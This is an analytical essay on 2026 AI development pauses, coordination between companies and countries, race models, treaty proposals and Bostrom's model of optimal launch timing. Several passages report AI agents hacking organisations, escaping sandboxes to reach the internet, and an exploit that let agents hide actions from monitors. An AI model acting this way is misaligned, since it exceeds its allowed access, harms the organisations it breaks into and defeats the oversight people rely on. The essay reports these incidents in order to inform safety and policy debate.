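The first slowdown of 2026 followed the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a restricted way to run code, then examined each workload before letting it resume.

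OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results on tasks, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It delayed its largest planned run for longer, restarting it on 28 August under new safety and security requirements, according to its *Path to Astra*. By then the company had found early evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cyber ability in its own safety framework. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called the slowdown possibly the first public case of a leading company slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns.

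OpenAI used most of the time for engineering. It isolated the systems that run untrusted code and cut more of them off from the internet. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, it extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools. It also ran smaller training experiments to look for misbehaviour before starting the large training run. It moved its safety and alignment work to the new environments first, which suggests the stoppage had interrupted some of that work too. A two-week pause like this gives alignment researchers less than two extra weeks.

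Some of the slowdown is permanent. OpenAI estimated that monitoring a model adds about 20% to the computing power it uses. If that applied to all of a company's computing, and research speed rose with the square root of computing power, as Gan assumes, research would be about 9% slower. A company whose rivals did no such monitoring would lose about a month of lead each year. The actual loss would be smaller, since much of a company's computing needs no monitoring.

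Rivals do not seem to have slowed down during the pause. Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 within weeks, and PYMNTS ran the headline *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*, though a headline is thin evidence. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks that summer, but it had its own reasons. On 30 July it had disclosed that Claude had hacked three organisations, according to the list of incidents in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Companies seem to slow down more readily after their own accidents than because a rival has done so.

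### The September pause and the shelved model

In September, an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models, this time for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of those models on 1 October.

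During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. They succeeded by exploiting previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how OpenAI had set up its services. Some escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and reported them to the software's maintainers. One of the flaws was in Brotli, a data compression tool that much of the web relies on.

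These 11 productive days show how AI assistance can make a short pause more useful. They also show how much the August work had missed, since the second pause began about three weeks after OpenAI restarted its largest run under stricter rules. OpenAI said its red team had found no route to the internet that agents could easily exploit while hiding from the monitors. However, The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a pilot review by METR and Redwood Research earlier in the year had found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

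On 28 September, while the pause was in force, OpenAI also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns. The company said it had to balance the model's ability against its unauthorised behaviour. A cancelled release differs from a training pause. The company loses sales and customers don't get the model, but the company can still use it for its own research. If the greatest danger begins with internal deployment, as Nardo thinks, cancelling a release adds to crunch time only if the company also restricts what its own staff and agents do with the model.

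### Anthropic's November delay

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pre-training of its next model from November until at least January. Pre-training is the long first stage of training, which uses vast amounts of data. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called the decision proactive and not a response to any security incident. The two OpenAI pauses, by contrast, both followed accidents.

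Anthropic is using the extra six weeks to move technical staff to safety, security and alignment projects and to build computing systems that better protect its model weights from theft. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company has also paused the general release of new frontier models, and that Amodei called the resulting delays costly. Anthropic had gone public only eleven days earlier, so it now has public shareholders who may object.

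The work on preventing theft could offset part of the delay. If better security stops a rival from stealing methods that would have saved it a month, Anthropic's lead is a month longer than it otherwise would be, and the company can use that month later.

As an experiment, Amodei also committed Anthropic to waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research to make future models more capable. This lengthens early crunch time, at least for the use that worries people most. The wait is much longer than the 24 hours Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, but staff may use the model for other work during the 14 days, which could reveal problems that tests miss.

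OpenAI's leaders published similar concerns on the same day and proposed shared limits, but they did not announce a matching delay.

### How much time the pauses bought

A pause can postpone dangerous capabilities by much less time than the pause itself lasts. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate the effect of Anthropic's steps. The median estimate was that the six-week delay in pre-training would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days. He thinks this is slightly too low, but even a week would be only a sixth of the delay in pre-training.

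The main reason is that progress can rebound after any early pause. The rest of the company's research continues during the pause, so the large run starts in January from a better recipe.

Lifland expects a longer delay from the waiting period. He estimates that if the company kept to 14 days throughout takeoff, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. The effect is larger because the wait recurs with each new model. Each time the company trains a better research assistant, it has to keep using the old one for another two weeks, which delays the gains that would have fed into the next model.

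Amodei recommends a law requiring 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that this would postpone the two milestones by about two months and by 3.5 to 5 months. Lifland generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement. Anthropic's rule covers only models that advance the frontier, and a company that improves its systems in many small steps might have few such models. All the estimates are medians of wide distributions.

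These figures don't include the alignment work that staff moved from other projects could do during the six weeks. If 100 people moved, they would do about 11.5 person-years of safety work, whether or not the danger was postponed by the full six weeks. For a company that can't delay for long, reassigning staff may matter more than the delay itself.

Even so, the time one company can buy by slowing down alone is small compared with what Amodei wants. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used it to improve alignment. He thought a pause in 2023 made little sense because models were then too weak to show the relevant failures, and he compared studying them to learning human psychology from bacteria. He thinks current models are rich enough to learn from.

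OpenAI's two pauses add up to less than four weeks. If Lifland is roughly right, Anthropic's six-week delay and its waiting period together would postpone full automation of AI research by under three weeks. Each company has so far gained a few per cent of the year or two that Amodei asks for. Lifland thinks even that is too short, because making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. No company has a lead that long, and he says the United States' lead over China is nowhere near that long either.

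### If the careful company slows, who leads?

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to include a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Anthropic dropped the pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Under the new version, it would not necessarily pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Nardo had thought that responsible scaling policies were the right form for a pause, so the change removed one of the few commitments that might have led to a long pause.

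The reasoning is that a company with no lead gains little by stopping alone, because a developer that may be less careful would build the dangerous system at nearly the same time. Amodei (2026) makes a broader version of the argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely. This is weaker than the old pledge because it depends on what the company believes, not on whether particular safeguards exist. However, the November delay went ahead without a pledge requiring it.

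Larsen and colleagues had discussed the same objection in 2022. If the careful companies slow down, a newer and less careful one might build the first transformative AI. Larsen considered this the strongest argument against buying time. The group offered several replies, some of which have held up better than others.

They pointed first to the lead of more than six months, which would give the careful companies room to slow down. They conceded that if scale is critical, a few very large projects will be ahead, and slowing only the most cautious of them would probably do harm. That concession now matters more than their first point, because several very large companies are close together and at least one near the front, Meta, kept releasing models while OpenAI was pausing.

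Another reply was that careful practices can spread. If audits become normal, talented people may refuse to work for a company that avoids them, and a later law could make them compulsory. Amodei says he asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice once a few people have done so. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but suspects that some candidates name the practice to look like a good fit for Anthropic. He also argues that a company that races to the front to set an example encourages others to race. Amodei partly agrees, saying that being ahead both strengthens the example and accelerates the field.

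Larsen and colleagues also noted that some ways of buying time lengthen the leaders' lead, for instance by making it harder for new companies to enter the field. They thought measures that slow everyone were good in nearly all cases. Their view supports buying time in general but doesn't help a company that slows down alone.

In their last reply, they were willing to accept a lower chance that the eventual builder would use a solution to alignment in return for a higher chance that one exists. They thought most of the danger came from nobody having a solution. As an invented example, suppose there is a 30% chance that researchers find a solution in time and an 80% chance that whoever builds the first dangerous system uses it, which gives a 24% chance of success by this route. If a delay raises the chance of a solution to 40% but lets a less careful company catch up, the delay is worthwhile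 as long as the chance that the builder uses the solution stays above 60%, since 40% of 60% is also 24%.

The trade therefore depends on how much a solution needs the extra time and how much worse the rival would be. A pause of a few weeks probably changes neither by much. The objection is weak against the pauses of 2026, which left the same companies near the front, but much stronger against a long pause by one company, which would lose its place. So people who think only years of work would help have little reason to recommend a unilateral pause, except as a signal to others.

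People also disagree about how much worse the rival would be and how fast it would move. thezvi thinks the United States has a longer lead over China than Amodei allows, particularly if the question is whether China would then push the frontier much further itself. Catching up by copying is easier than advancing with no one to copy. If that is right, a leader that stops may be caught long before its rival gets far ahead. That delay does not help much if the rival is already dangerous when it catches up.

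### What a careful company can do with a short lead

A planning essay on Redwood Research's blog describes three possible goals for a responsible developer: making AIs trustworthy enough to take over safety research from people, helping bring about a long coordinated pause, or leaving the race in a way that draws attention to the danger.

Handing the research over to AIs makes the best use of a short lead if the company times its pause well. It also depends most on technical success, because the company has to judge correctly that the AIs are trustworthy. OpenAI spent weeks securing its research environments against models that nobody claims were trying to take over, and agents still found ways out. A company that plans to use a four-month lead this way should probably do such security work beforehand.

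Helping to bring about a coordinated pause could add years, but the company doesn't control whether one happens. It might contribute by pausing briefly and openly, which would use up some of its lead but may persuade others that it is serious. Lifland recommends pausing AI development as a whole as soon as possible, trying hard to reach an international agreement, and resuming only if negotiations fail, as slowly as possible without losing to China. If nobody responded to the company's early pause, it would have less of its lead left for safety research.

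A company that leaves the race gives up its whole lead at once. Other things equal, this delays the first dangerous system by at most the four months in the earlier example, and the company gets no chance to study that system. Leaving would be the better choice only if it changed what rivals or governments did, or if the company's own discoveries had been speeding everyone else up. The second may well be true of a leader whose rivals copy a lot from it. Amodei promises to stop if safe development proves impossible, but thezvi's doubt about this promise seems fair, because Amodei does not explain how Anthropic would find out in time.

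## What can coordination between companies and governments add?

A company that slows down alone can postpone the danger by no more than its lead over its rivals. If its rivals agree to slow down too, the delay can last as long as the agreement does. But such agreements are hard to reach and to keep, because each company may do better by racing, whatever the others do.

### Why two companies may race when both would rather slow down

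*To regulate or not* (2019) models AI races mathematically. Teams pay to follow safety procedures and move faster if they skip them. In a version from *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), teams also share the market in proportion to their speed, and a disaster becomes more likely the more often the winner skipped its precautions.

In an invented example, two companies compete for a market worth 100, and a catastrophe would leave both with nothing. If one races while the other slows down, the racer gets 80% of the market.

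| What the companies do | Chance of catastrophe | Expected value to each |
|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 10% | 45 and 45 |
| One races, the other slows down | 30% | 56 for the racer, 14 for the other |
| Both race | 40% | 30 and 30 |

If the rival slows down, a company gets 56 by racing and 45 by slowing down. If the rival races, it gets 30 by racing and 14 by slowing down. So both companies race and get 30 each, although each would get 45 if both slowed down. Exchanging promises doesn't help, because a company that believes its rival's promise still gains by racing.

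The result depends on how dangerous the companies think racing is. If they thought one company racing alone would raise the chance of catastrophe to 50%, that company's expected payoff would be only 40, and each company would slow down if it expected the other to.

Inspections can have the same effect without changing anybody's view of the danger. Suppose each company promises to slow down only while the other does, and inspectors have some chance of catching a cheating company early enough for the other to start racing too. A company that cheats gets 30 if it is caught and 56 if it isn't. Cheating is worse than keeping the promise once the chance of detection exceeds about 42%, so inspectors can deter cheating even if they would miss it more than half the time.

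Each company also has to think its rival might keep the agreement, because both would still race if each expected the other to cheat. If cheating has an 80% chance of being detected, a company does better by keeping the agreement as long as it thinks there is at least a one-in-four chance that its rival will too. Companies therefore need less trust in each other when checks are good, but they still need some.

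### More teams and better-informed teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race among any number of teams to build the first powerful AI. The model draws each team's skill at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins. If its safety level is 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and otherwise causes a disaster.

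A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anybody's skill, including its own. If a team lowers its safety s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Each extra win is worth s × e more than letting a rival win. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, where n is the number of teams, and in that case it has added ε to the chance of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

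s = μ / (e × n).

More teams and more enmity both lower safety. Safety rises with μ because a team gains less by cutting corners when skill matters more. The table shows the chance of disaster, calculated from the paper's formulas, when μ is 2 and enmity is at its maximum.

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill, not even their own | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own skill | 33% | 67% |
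| Everybody's skill | 42% | 67% |

The zero is a borderline case, because two teams that knew nothing would have a 50% chance of disaster if μ were 1. Halving the enmity substantially lowers the figures for five teams, to 20%, 44% and 45%.

Knowledge of skill levels does harm because it lets teams see when cutting corners on safety would benefit them. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks. If everyone's skill is public, the leader bases its safety level on its lead over the second team. With maximum enmity, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of only 0.3.

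However, more teams make the race safer if skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own skill, because a weak team is then less likely to win. When μ is 10, the risk falls from 1.3% with two teams to 0.5% with five. It can also be safer for teams to know each other's skill if enmity and μ are both low.

The teams in this model cannot make agreements, so they can use what they learn about one another only to race better. These results therefore do not necessarily count against letting companies inspect one another. Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams, building trust and agreeing to be safer than each team would choose to be alone. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the model and shows why teams might accept such an agreement. For a given number of teams and level of enmity, each team's expected payoff is proportional to the expected safety of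 the winner, so all would gain from a rule that made every team safer.

An inspector can help enforce such a rule by reporting whether a company is within the agreed limits. Reporting the capabilities of the company's newest model would be riskier, because a rival that learned it was only slightly behind might speed up.

### Sharing safety methods

Safety teams at different companies can cooperate without agreeing on how fast to develop AI. As Nardo points out, a company loses little by sharing a safety method. Each company also benefits directly from making its rivals' models safer if a catastrophe at one company would harm them all.

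When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, each brought different tests and a motive to look for faults. But both companies had already released the models. For such testing to help during early crunch time, a company would have to give a competitor's staff access to a new model before its own engineers had used it, which is when it has the most reason to keep the model secret.

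Sharing test results could save several weeks in a short crunch time. Suppose three companies each need to test the same three methods, and each test takes ten days. A company working alone needs 30 days. If each company tests one method and they exchange results, all three finish in ten days. This works only if their models are similar enough for the results to carry over and the companies reach the same stage at about the same time. If one company is six months ahead, it has to do all the tests itself, and the others get the results without doing any tests. The leader might still want to share them, because it would then have less to fear from the companies behind it.

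*Ways to buy time*, a follow-up to the 2022 proposal that more researchers work on buying time, lists ways to prepare for this kind of cooperation. Companies can hold joint events, such as Anthropic's interpretability retreat, or run fellowships that bring safety researchers together with people who build the models. It also mentions a clause in OpenAI's charter under which OpenAI would stop competing with another project that was close to building AGI and assist it instead. Following the clause would end a race between the two projects and combine their staffs, but someone would have to decide when the other project was close enough.

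The same list warns that joint events can spread ideas for making AI more capable. One reader thought that about half of the proposals would do harm if carried out badly, and that safety and governance teams inside the companies were already doing the rest and were better placed to do it.

Sharing methods makes the available time more productive and gives researchers at different companies some practice in working together, but it does not by itself delay advanced AI. The six companies that signed the White House accord in September promised to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. These meetings would give them a place to share methods, though doing so remains voluntary as of December 2026.

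### A common pace for the industry

Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* asked for an extra year or two and proposed three steps: putting outside evaluators inside the companies, coordinating the industry's pace, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. The news agency ANI reported in September 2026 that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised to match that commitment.

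Embedded evaluators do not buy time on their own, but they could do the checking the two companies in the example needed. To do this, they would have to monitor how fast a company is going and be free to tell its rivals if it broke a limit. An evaluator who looks only for dangerous behaviour could improve safety without making a company any more willing to slow down.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives the largest published estimate of what a common pace could add. It models three companies moving up the capability scale used in Gan's earlier models, each choosing what share of its computing power to spend on capability research. Without a common rule, the companies each choose 50% and finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule that maximises their combined payoff, they take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe falls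 to 4.1%. If only one company adopts the lower share set by that rule, its rivals slow down only partly, and the industry gets much less of the benefit.

The 75% is the upper end of the range Gan considers, and the companies' behaviour is partly assumed, because the paper sets the strength of competition so that racing companies spend 50% on research. It is still useful to work out how strict a common rule would have to be, and the paper's formula for the arrival date gives these figures.

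| Extra time gained by all companies | Share of computing power left for capability research |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| About four months | 25% |
| One year | 8% |
| Two years | 1.6% |
| Just over four years (the 69-month rule) | 0.06% |

If the formula is roughly right, Amodei's extra year or two would require every leading company to cut capability research by more than four-fifths for the whole period. Halving it would gain only four months. The cuts must be this deep because the model assumes computing power keeps growing whatever the companies do, so even a tiny share of it soon supports a lot of research. An agreement that also slowed the growth of computing power could be much less severe.

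Gan also finds that racing companies would slow to the coordinated pace if they all published their capability discoveries immediately, because no company could then get ahead. *Slowing AI* argues nearly the opposite, that ideas should spread more slowly. Both could be right in different settings, since secrecy helps a careful leader that intends to use its lead for safety, while openness helps when no company is willing to do that. Gan notes that in practice companies publish late and leave things out, and that foreign rivals can also read what they publish.

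### The White House accord

The accord that President Trump signed on 29 September with leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI is the closest thing to an industry-wide commitment. It has four layers: controls that monitor models during training and use, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee that makes sure the company fixes the problems. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a single page that the companies signed voluntarily. The accord doesn't specify a common auditor or testing method, so two companies could pass quite different audits.

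Gan expects that the accord will not slow the race because it sets no speed limit or penalties, so each company gains as much from speeding up as before. Audits could still lower the risk if they led companies to do more safety work. In the model, raising every company's safety share from 5% to 25% of its computing power cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 53.6%, even though the companies keep racing. That reduction is substantial but less than a third of what the common rule achieves.

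Companies have only begun to carry out the accord. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the signatories met officials on 3 December and agreed to form an internal team and hire an auditor by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have their board committees meet by then. The government's new Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates federal policy on AI, is due to report about the same time.

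A later law might make the accord matter more. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* reports that the document allows governments to write its measures into laws or regulations. Once every company has an auditor with access to its computing records, a government that wanted to limit the speed of AI development would have less monitoring to set up. Companies that agreed on a speed limit among themselves might also need the government to protect them from competition law.

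### A treaty to halt superintelligence

American companies could keep to a common pace only as long as they stayed ahead of everybody else. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, has drafted a treaty meant to remove this limit. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China stopped together but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years. They therefore want the United States and China to lead a coalition that includes nearly every state.

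The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 operations. Developers could carry out runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations with approval and monitoring, and smaller runs freely. This is a severe limit, since several existing models took more than this to train. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took roughly 4 × 10^24 operations. People could keep using existing models.

Inspectors could enforce the limit because large training runs need thousands of expensive, specialised chips. The coalition would find existing chips through sales records, power consumption, intelligence work and whistleblowers, and track new ones from the few factories that can make them. Anyone with chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s (a common AI chip) would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each does about 10^15 operations a second in practice,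 a training run on all 16 would take two years to reach the banned level, but only about a week to reach the monitored one.

Limits on computing power weaken over time because researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the number needed falls by a factor of three each year. After five years at that rate, about 4 × 10^21 operations would achieve what 10^24 does now, which is below the level anyone would be monitoring. A single discovery can also bring years of improvement at once. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven.

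For this reason the treaty would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer, although, according to the proposal, banning research is normally a bad idea. Governments would check compliance by interviewing researchers, protecting whistleblowers and gathering intelligence. This might work because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. It still seems much harder than counting chips, since a researcher can have an idea anywhere.

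The treaty could buy decades. It would end only under the right conditions, such as a years-long record of solved alignment problems and wide agreement that the methods work. It would also give governments time to deal with unemployment, the misuse of AI and dangerous concentrations of power. But the United States would give up its technological lead, everybody would lose the benefits of better AI, and inspections might expose secrets. The treaty's drafters acknowledge that the political will for it does not exist. They propose to start with transparency and confidence-building measures and add the rest in stages.

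### Checking what a rival country does

Plan A relies on similar inspections but uses them to slow development instead of halting it. In the scenario, developers move nearly all AI chips into licensed data centres, called whitesites, and each country sends auditors to the other's sites. A ceiling on capabilities rises at the same rate for both countries.

The plan estimates that governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips. As Astral Codex Ten explains, it assumes that China hides the other 1.5% and uses them to build the most dangerous AI it can. The plan estimates that this secret programme would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, which looks roughly reasonable. If research speed rises with the square root of computing power, a project with 1.5% of the chips would go about an eighth as fast as one with all of them, so a takeoff that normally lasts 18 months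 would take about 12 years.

A critic of the plan agrees that it is unusually rigorous about things people can count, but says someone still has to interpret the evidence. If a data centre's records are inconsistent, an official has to decide whether the cause is an accounting error or a secret project, and may have strong reasons to choose the answer that keeps the agreement alive, or the one that ends it. The payoff example has the same weakness, since detection helps only if the other side believes the inspectors and acts on what they find.

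### The dialogue between the United States and China

The US and Chinese governments have so far agreed to much less. Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports that after their September summit, both said they would hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two governments also expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026) adds that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 18–19 November was to take the dialogue further. It notes that Trump had been reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

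Even the incident channel would first require each country to make companies report serious incidents, Paul Triolo, a specialist in China's technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. He said the two countries would then have to agree which incidents to pass on, and thought an AI agent breaking into websites in either country was a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Under that standard, a break-in that harmed nobody might go unreported, though it could be the best early warning.

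The dialogue does not directly buy time. It could let one country warn the other of an accident, so that the other has time to protect itself and does not mistake the accident for an attack. The two countries might also use it to negotiate limits. China's foreign ministry called the dialogue an "important pathway" for governing AI but wants the United Nations to have the central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks September's results may be close to the most that current relations allow. If he is right, neither Plan A nor the MIRI treaty is achievable until relations or the sense of danger change.

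### Global shutdown or controlled takeoff?

People who want an international agreement disagree about what it should do. Some support a global shutdown, such as the one in the MIRI treaty, which would stop development before anybody builds AI that can automate AI research. Others support a controlled takeoff, such as the one in Plan A, which would continue development slowly up to the most capable AIs that people can safely contain, then use those AIs for alignment research. Both groups expect people to eventually build superintelligence.

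Much depends on whether AIs that people contain but don't trust can do the important research. One advocate of Plan A finds this plausible but isn't confident, and says the plan can fall back on enhancing human intelligence if this approach fails. The advocate mainly objects that the treaty would slow prosaic safety research by keeping researchers on weaker models. Shutdown supporters reply that an AI able to do the hard parts of the research would already be too dangerous to use. Scher and colleagues add that early AIs of human-level ability may not solve the problem quickly, and that more capable ones would be more dangerous.

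In 2026, agents did well on work that a test could score but badly on work that only experts could judge, so their results don't settle this. The hard parts of alignment are probably the kind only experts can judge, which favours the shutdown side for now, though agents are improving quickly.

Stopping late also makes an agreement harder to enforce. If nobody has trained a dangerous model, inspectors only need to monitor training. Once one exists, they also have to control its use and prevent its theft. Nobody can reliably predict which training run will produce a dangerous model. Plan A allows such models despite the extra enforcement work, and keeps them inside the whitesites.

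The two sides also disagree about how long an agreement could last. Plan A's advocate reports that in the group's wargames, this sort of regime "often breaks down". The history of arms control partly supports this. As Astral Codex Ten points out, the last nuclear treaties between the United States and Russia lasted a few decades before they lapsed in 2026, while the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. If an agreement has a 5% chance of collapsing each year, it has a 60% chance of surviving ten years and a 21% chance of surviving thirty. At 2% a year, the chances are 82% and 55%. The risk of collapse is a strong reason to use the time quickly.

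The danger of a collapse depends partly on how advanced AI is when it happens. If Plan A failed in its eighth year, both countries would have AIs as able as top human experts and could race to superintelligence in perhaps a year. If a shutdown failed in its eighth year, they would start again from much weaker models. They would still have their chips, because the MIRI draft leaves existing ones in place. Its drafters considered dismantling the chip industry, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild, but thought leaving the chips in place was more likely to win agreement. Dismantling would also make hidden chips more valuable. A secret project with 100,000 of them would gain little while both countries have advanced AI, but might gain a decisive advantage if everybody else has stopped.

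It isn't clear whether a controlled takeoff or a shutdown would be easier to agree on. A controlled takeoff offers cures and economic growth within a decade, and Kokotajlo told Semafor that his group are "not exactly de-growthers". A shutdown would require everybody to give up those benefits. China, which is behind, might also welcome the enforced parity of a controlled takeoff. But Plan A would have AIs take over much of the economy before people fully trusted them, and its advocate concedes that voters who dislike technology might prefer a shutdown.

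A shutdown supporter in the same discussion argues that nobody will jump straight to either plan. Governments would start with whatever national and international cooperation they could get, and by the time they had built everything Plan A requires, a shutdown would be two or three steps away. Plan A's advocate replies that once the treaty's governing body began approving new development, the result would again be something like Plan A. If both are right, governments can register chips and open data centres to inspection before deciding where to stop. They would have to decide before companies trained an AI able to automate AI research, because the treaty's early halt would no longer be possible after that.

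## When does waiting cost more than it saves?

About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from ageing and disease. If a superintelligence that did what people wanted could cure these conditions, people it might have saved would die during each year of delay. Many of the people who agreed to a thirty-year halt would die before it ended. Anyone who wants to delay advanced AI therefore has to consider how much delay is too much.

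In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) tries to work out when waiting does more harm than good for people who are alive now. He takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of existing people. He leaves for future work the impersonal view, which also counts everybody who might be born later. He compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, who might get a better surgeon by waiting but could die first.

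### Forty years against 1,400

The simplest version of the model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Bostrom assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live. After a successful launch, medicine would hold everybody's annual risk of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. After a failed launch, everybody dies at once. If the chance of failure is x, launching gives an average of (1 − x) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 if x is below about 97%.

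The threshold is so high mainly because of the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the threshold would fall to 33%.

Bostrom told a critic that it would be highly misleading to conclude from the model that a 97% risk is acceptable. The model shows only that launching would raise average life expectancy under its assumptions. It leaves out how people feel about gambling with their lives, who gains and who loses, and the possibility of launching later.

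### When to stop waiting

The next version of the model allows a later launch. Let P be the chance that a launch today would kill everyone, and suppose safety research reduces P by a constant proportion k each year. The yearly death rate is m0 before launch and m1 after a successful launch, so life expectancy after a successful launch is 1/m1 years.

One more year of waiting has three effects on a person's expected years of life:

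- The risk of a failed launch falls by kP, which is worth kP/m1 years.
- The person lives through the year of waiting, which is worth one year.
- The person has a chance m0 of dying before the launch, and so of losing the (1 − P)/m1 years that it would have brought on average.

Waiting stops paying when the loss equals the two gains. Multiplying everything by m1 gives

kP + m1 = m0(1 − P), or P = (m0 − m1)/(k + m0).

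In this example, people die at a yearly rate of 1/40 before launch (m0) and 1/1400 after a successful one (m1). The risk of a failed launch starts at 50%, and safety research reduces it at a rate of 10% a year (k = 0.1). Waiting the first year lowers the risk by about five percentage points, while the chance of dying that year and missing a successful launch is only 1.25 points. Under the formula, it is best to launch when the risk has fallen to 19.4%, which takes about nine and a half years of safety research.

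| Launch after | Risk at launch | Share of people now alive who die first | Average years of life remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| No wait | 50% | 0% | 700 |
| 5 years | 30% | 12% | 870 |
| 9.5 years | 19% | 21% | 900 |
| 20 years | 7% | 39% | 810 |
| 30 years | 2% | 53% | 670 |

These figures agree with Bostrom's. He defines 10% annual progress as cutting the risk by exactly a tenth each year, which makes k about 0.105. His formula gives a risk of 18.6% after the 9.4-year delay he lists. The table also shows that the exact date matters little, since launching four or five years too early reduces the expected years by about 4%.

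The model probably overstates the harm of waiting, because it applies the same death rate every year. At a rate of 2.5% a year, about 200 million of the world's eight billion people would die in the first year, but about 170,000 people actually die each day, or 62 million a year. At that lower rate, the same formula would delay the launch for about 20 years, until the risk was 6 or 7%. The true rate would rise as the people now alive grew older, so the best wait lies somewhere between 9.5 and 20 years.

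A person who counts only existing people can therefore support a long delay. Greenblatt's estimates of takeover risk, for instance, fall from 75% with almost no time to 7% with ten years. Even if 22% of people died during those ten years, as the model implies, the average person's chance of living to see a successful launch would rise from 25% to about 72%. On these numbers, a ten-year delay would be worthwhile even if it caused only a third of the fall in risk and political will caused the rest.

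### Why fast and slow progress both favour an early launch

If safety research removes 99% of the remaining risk each year, a launch that starts at 50% risk should wait only about a year, because almost all the risk is gone by then. If research removes only 1% a year, Bostrom concludes that the launch should happen at once, because each year of waiting would lower the risk by half a percentage point but carry a 1.25% chance of dying before the launch.

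The best wait is longest when safety progress is neither very slow nor very fast. At a starting risk of 50%, the formula gives a maximum of about 9.6 years, when k, the rate of safety progress, is about 0.08. If k is below about 0.024, it is better not to wait at all. The best wait is longer when the starting risk is higher. At a starting risk of 99% and progress of 1% a year, it is 35.5 years.

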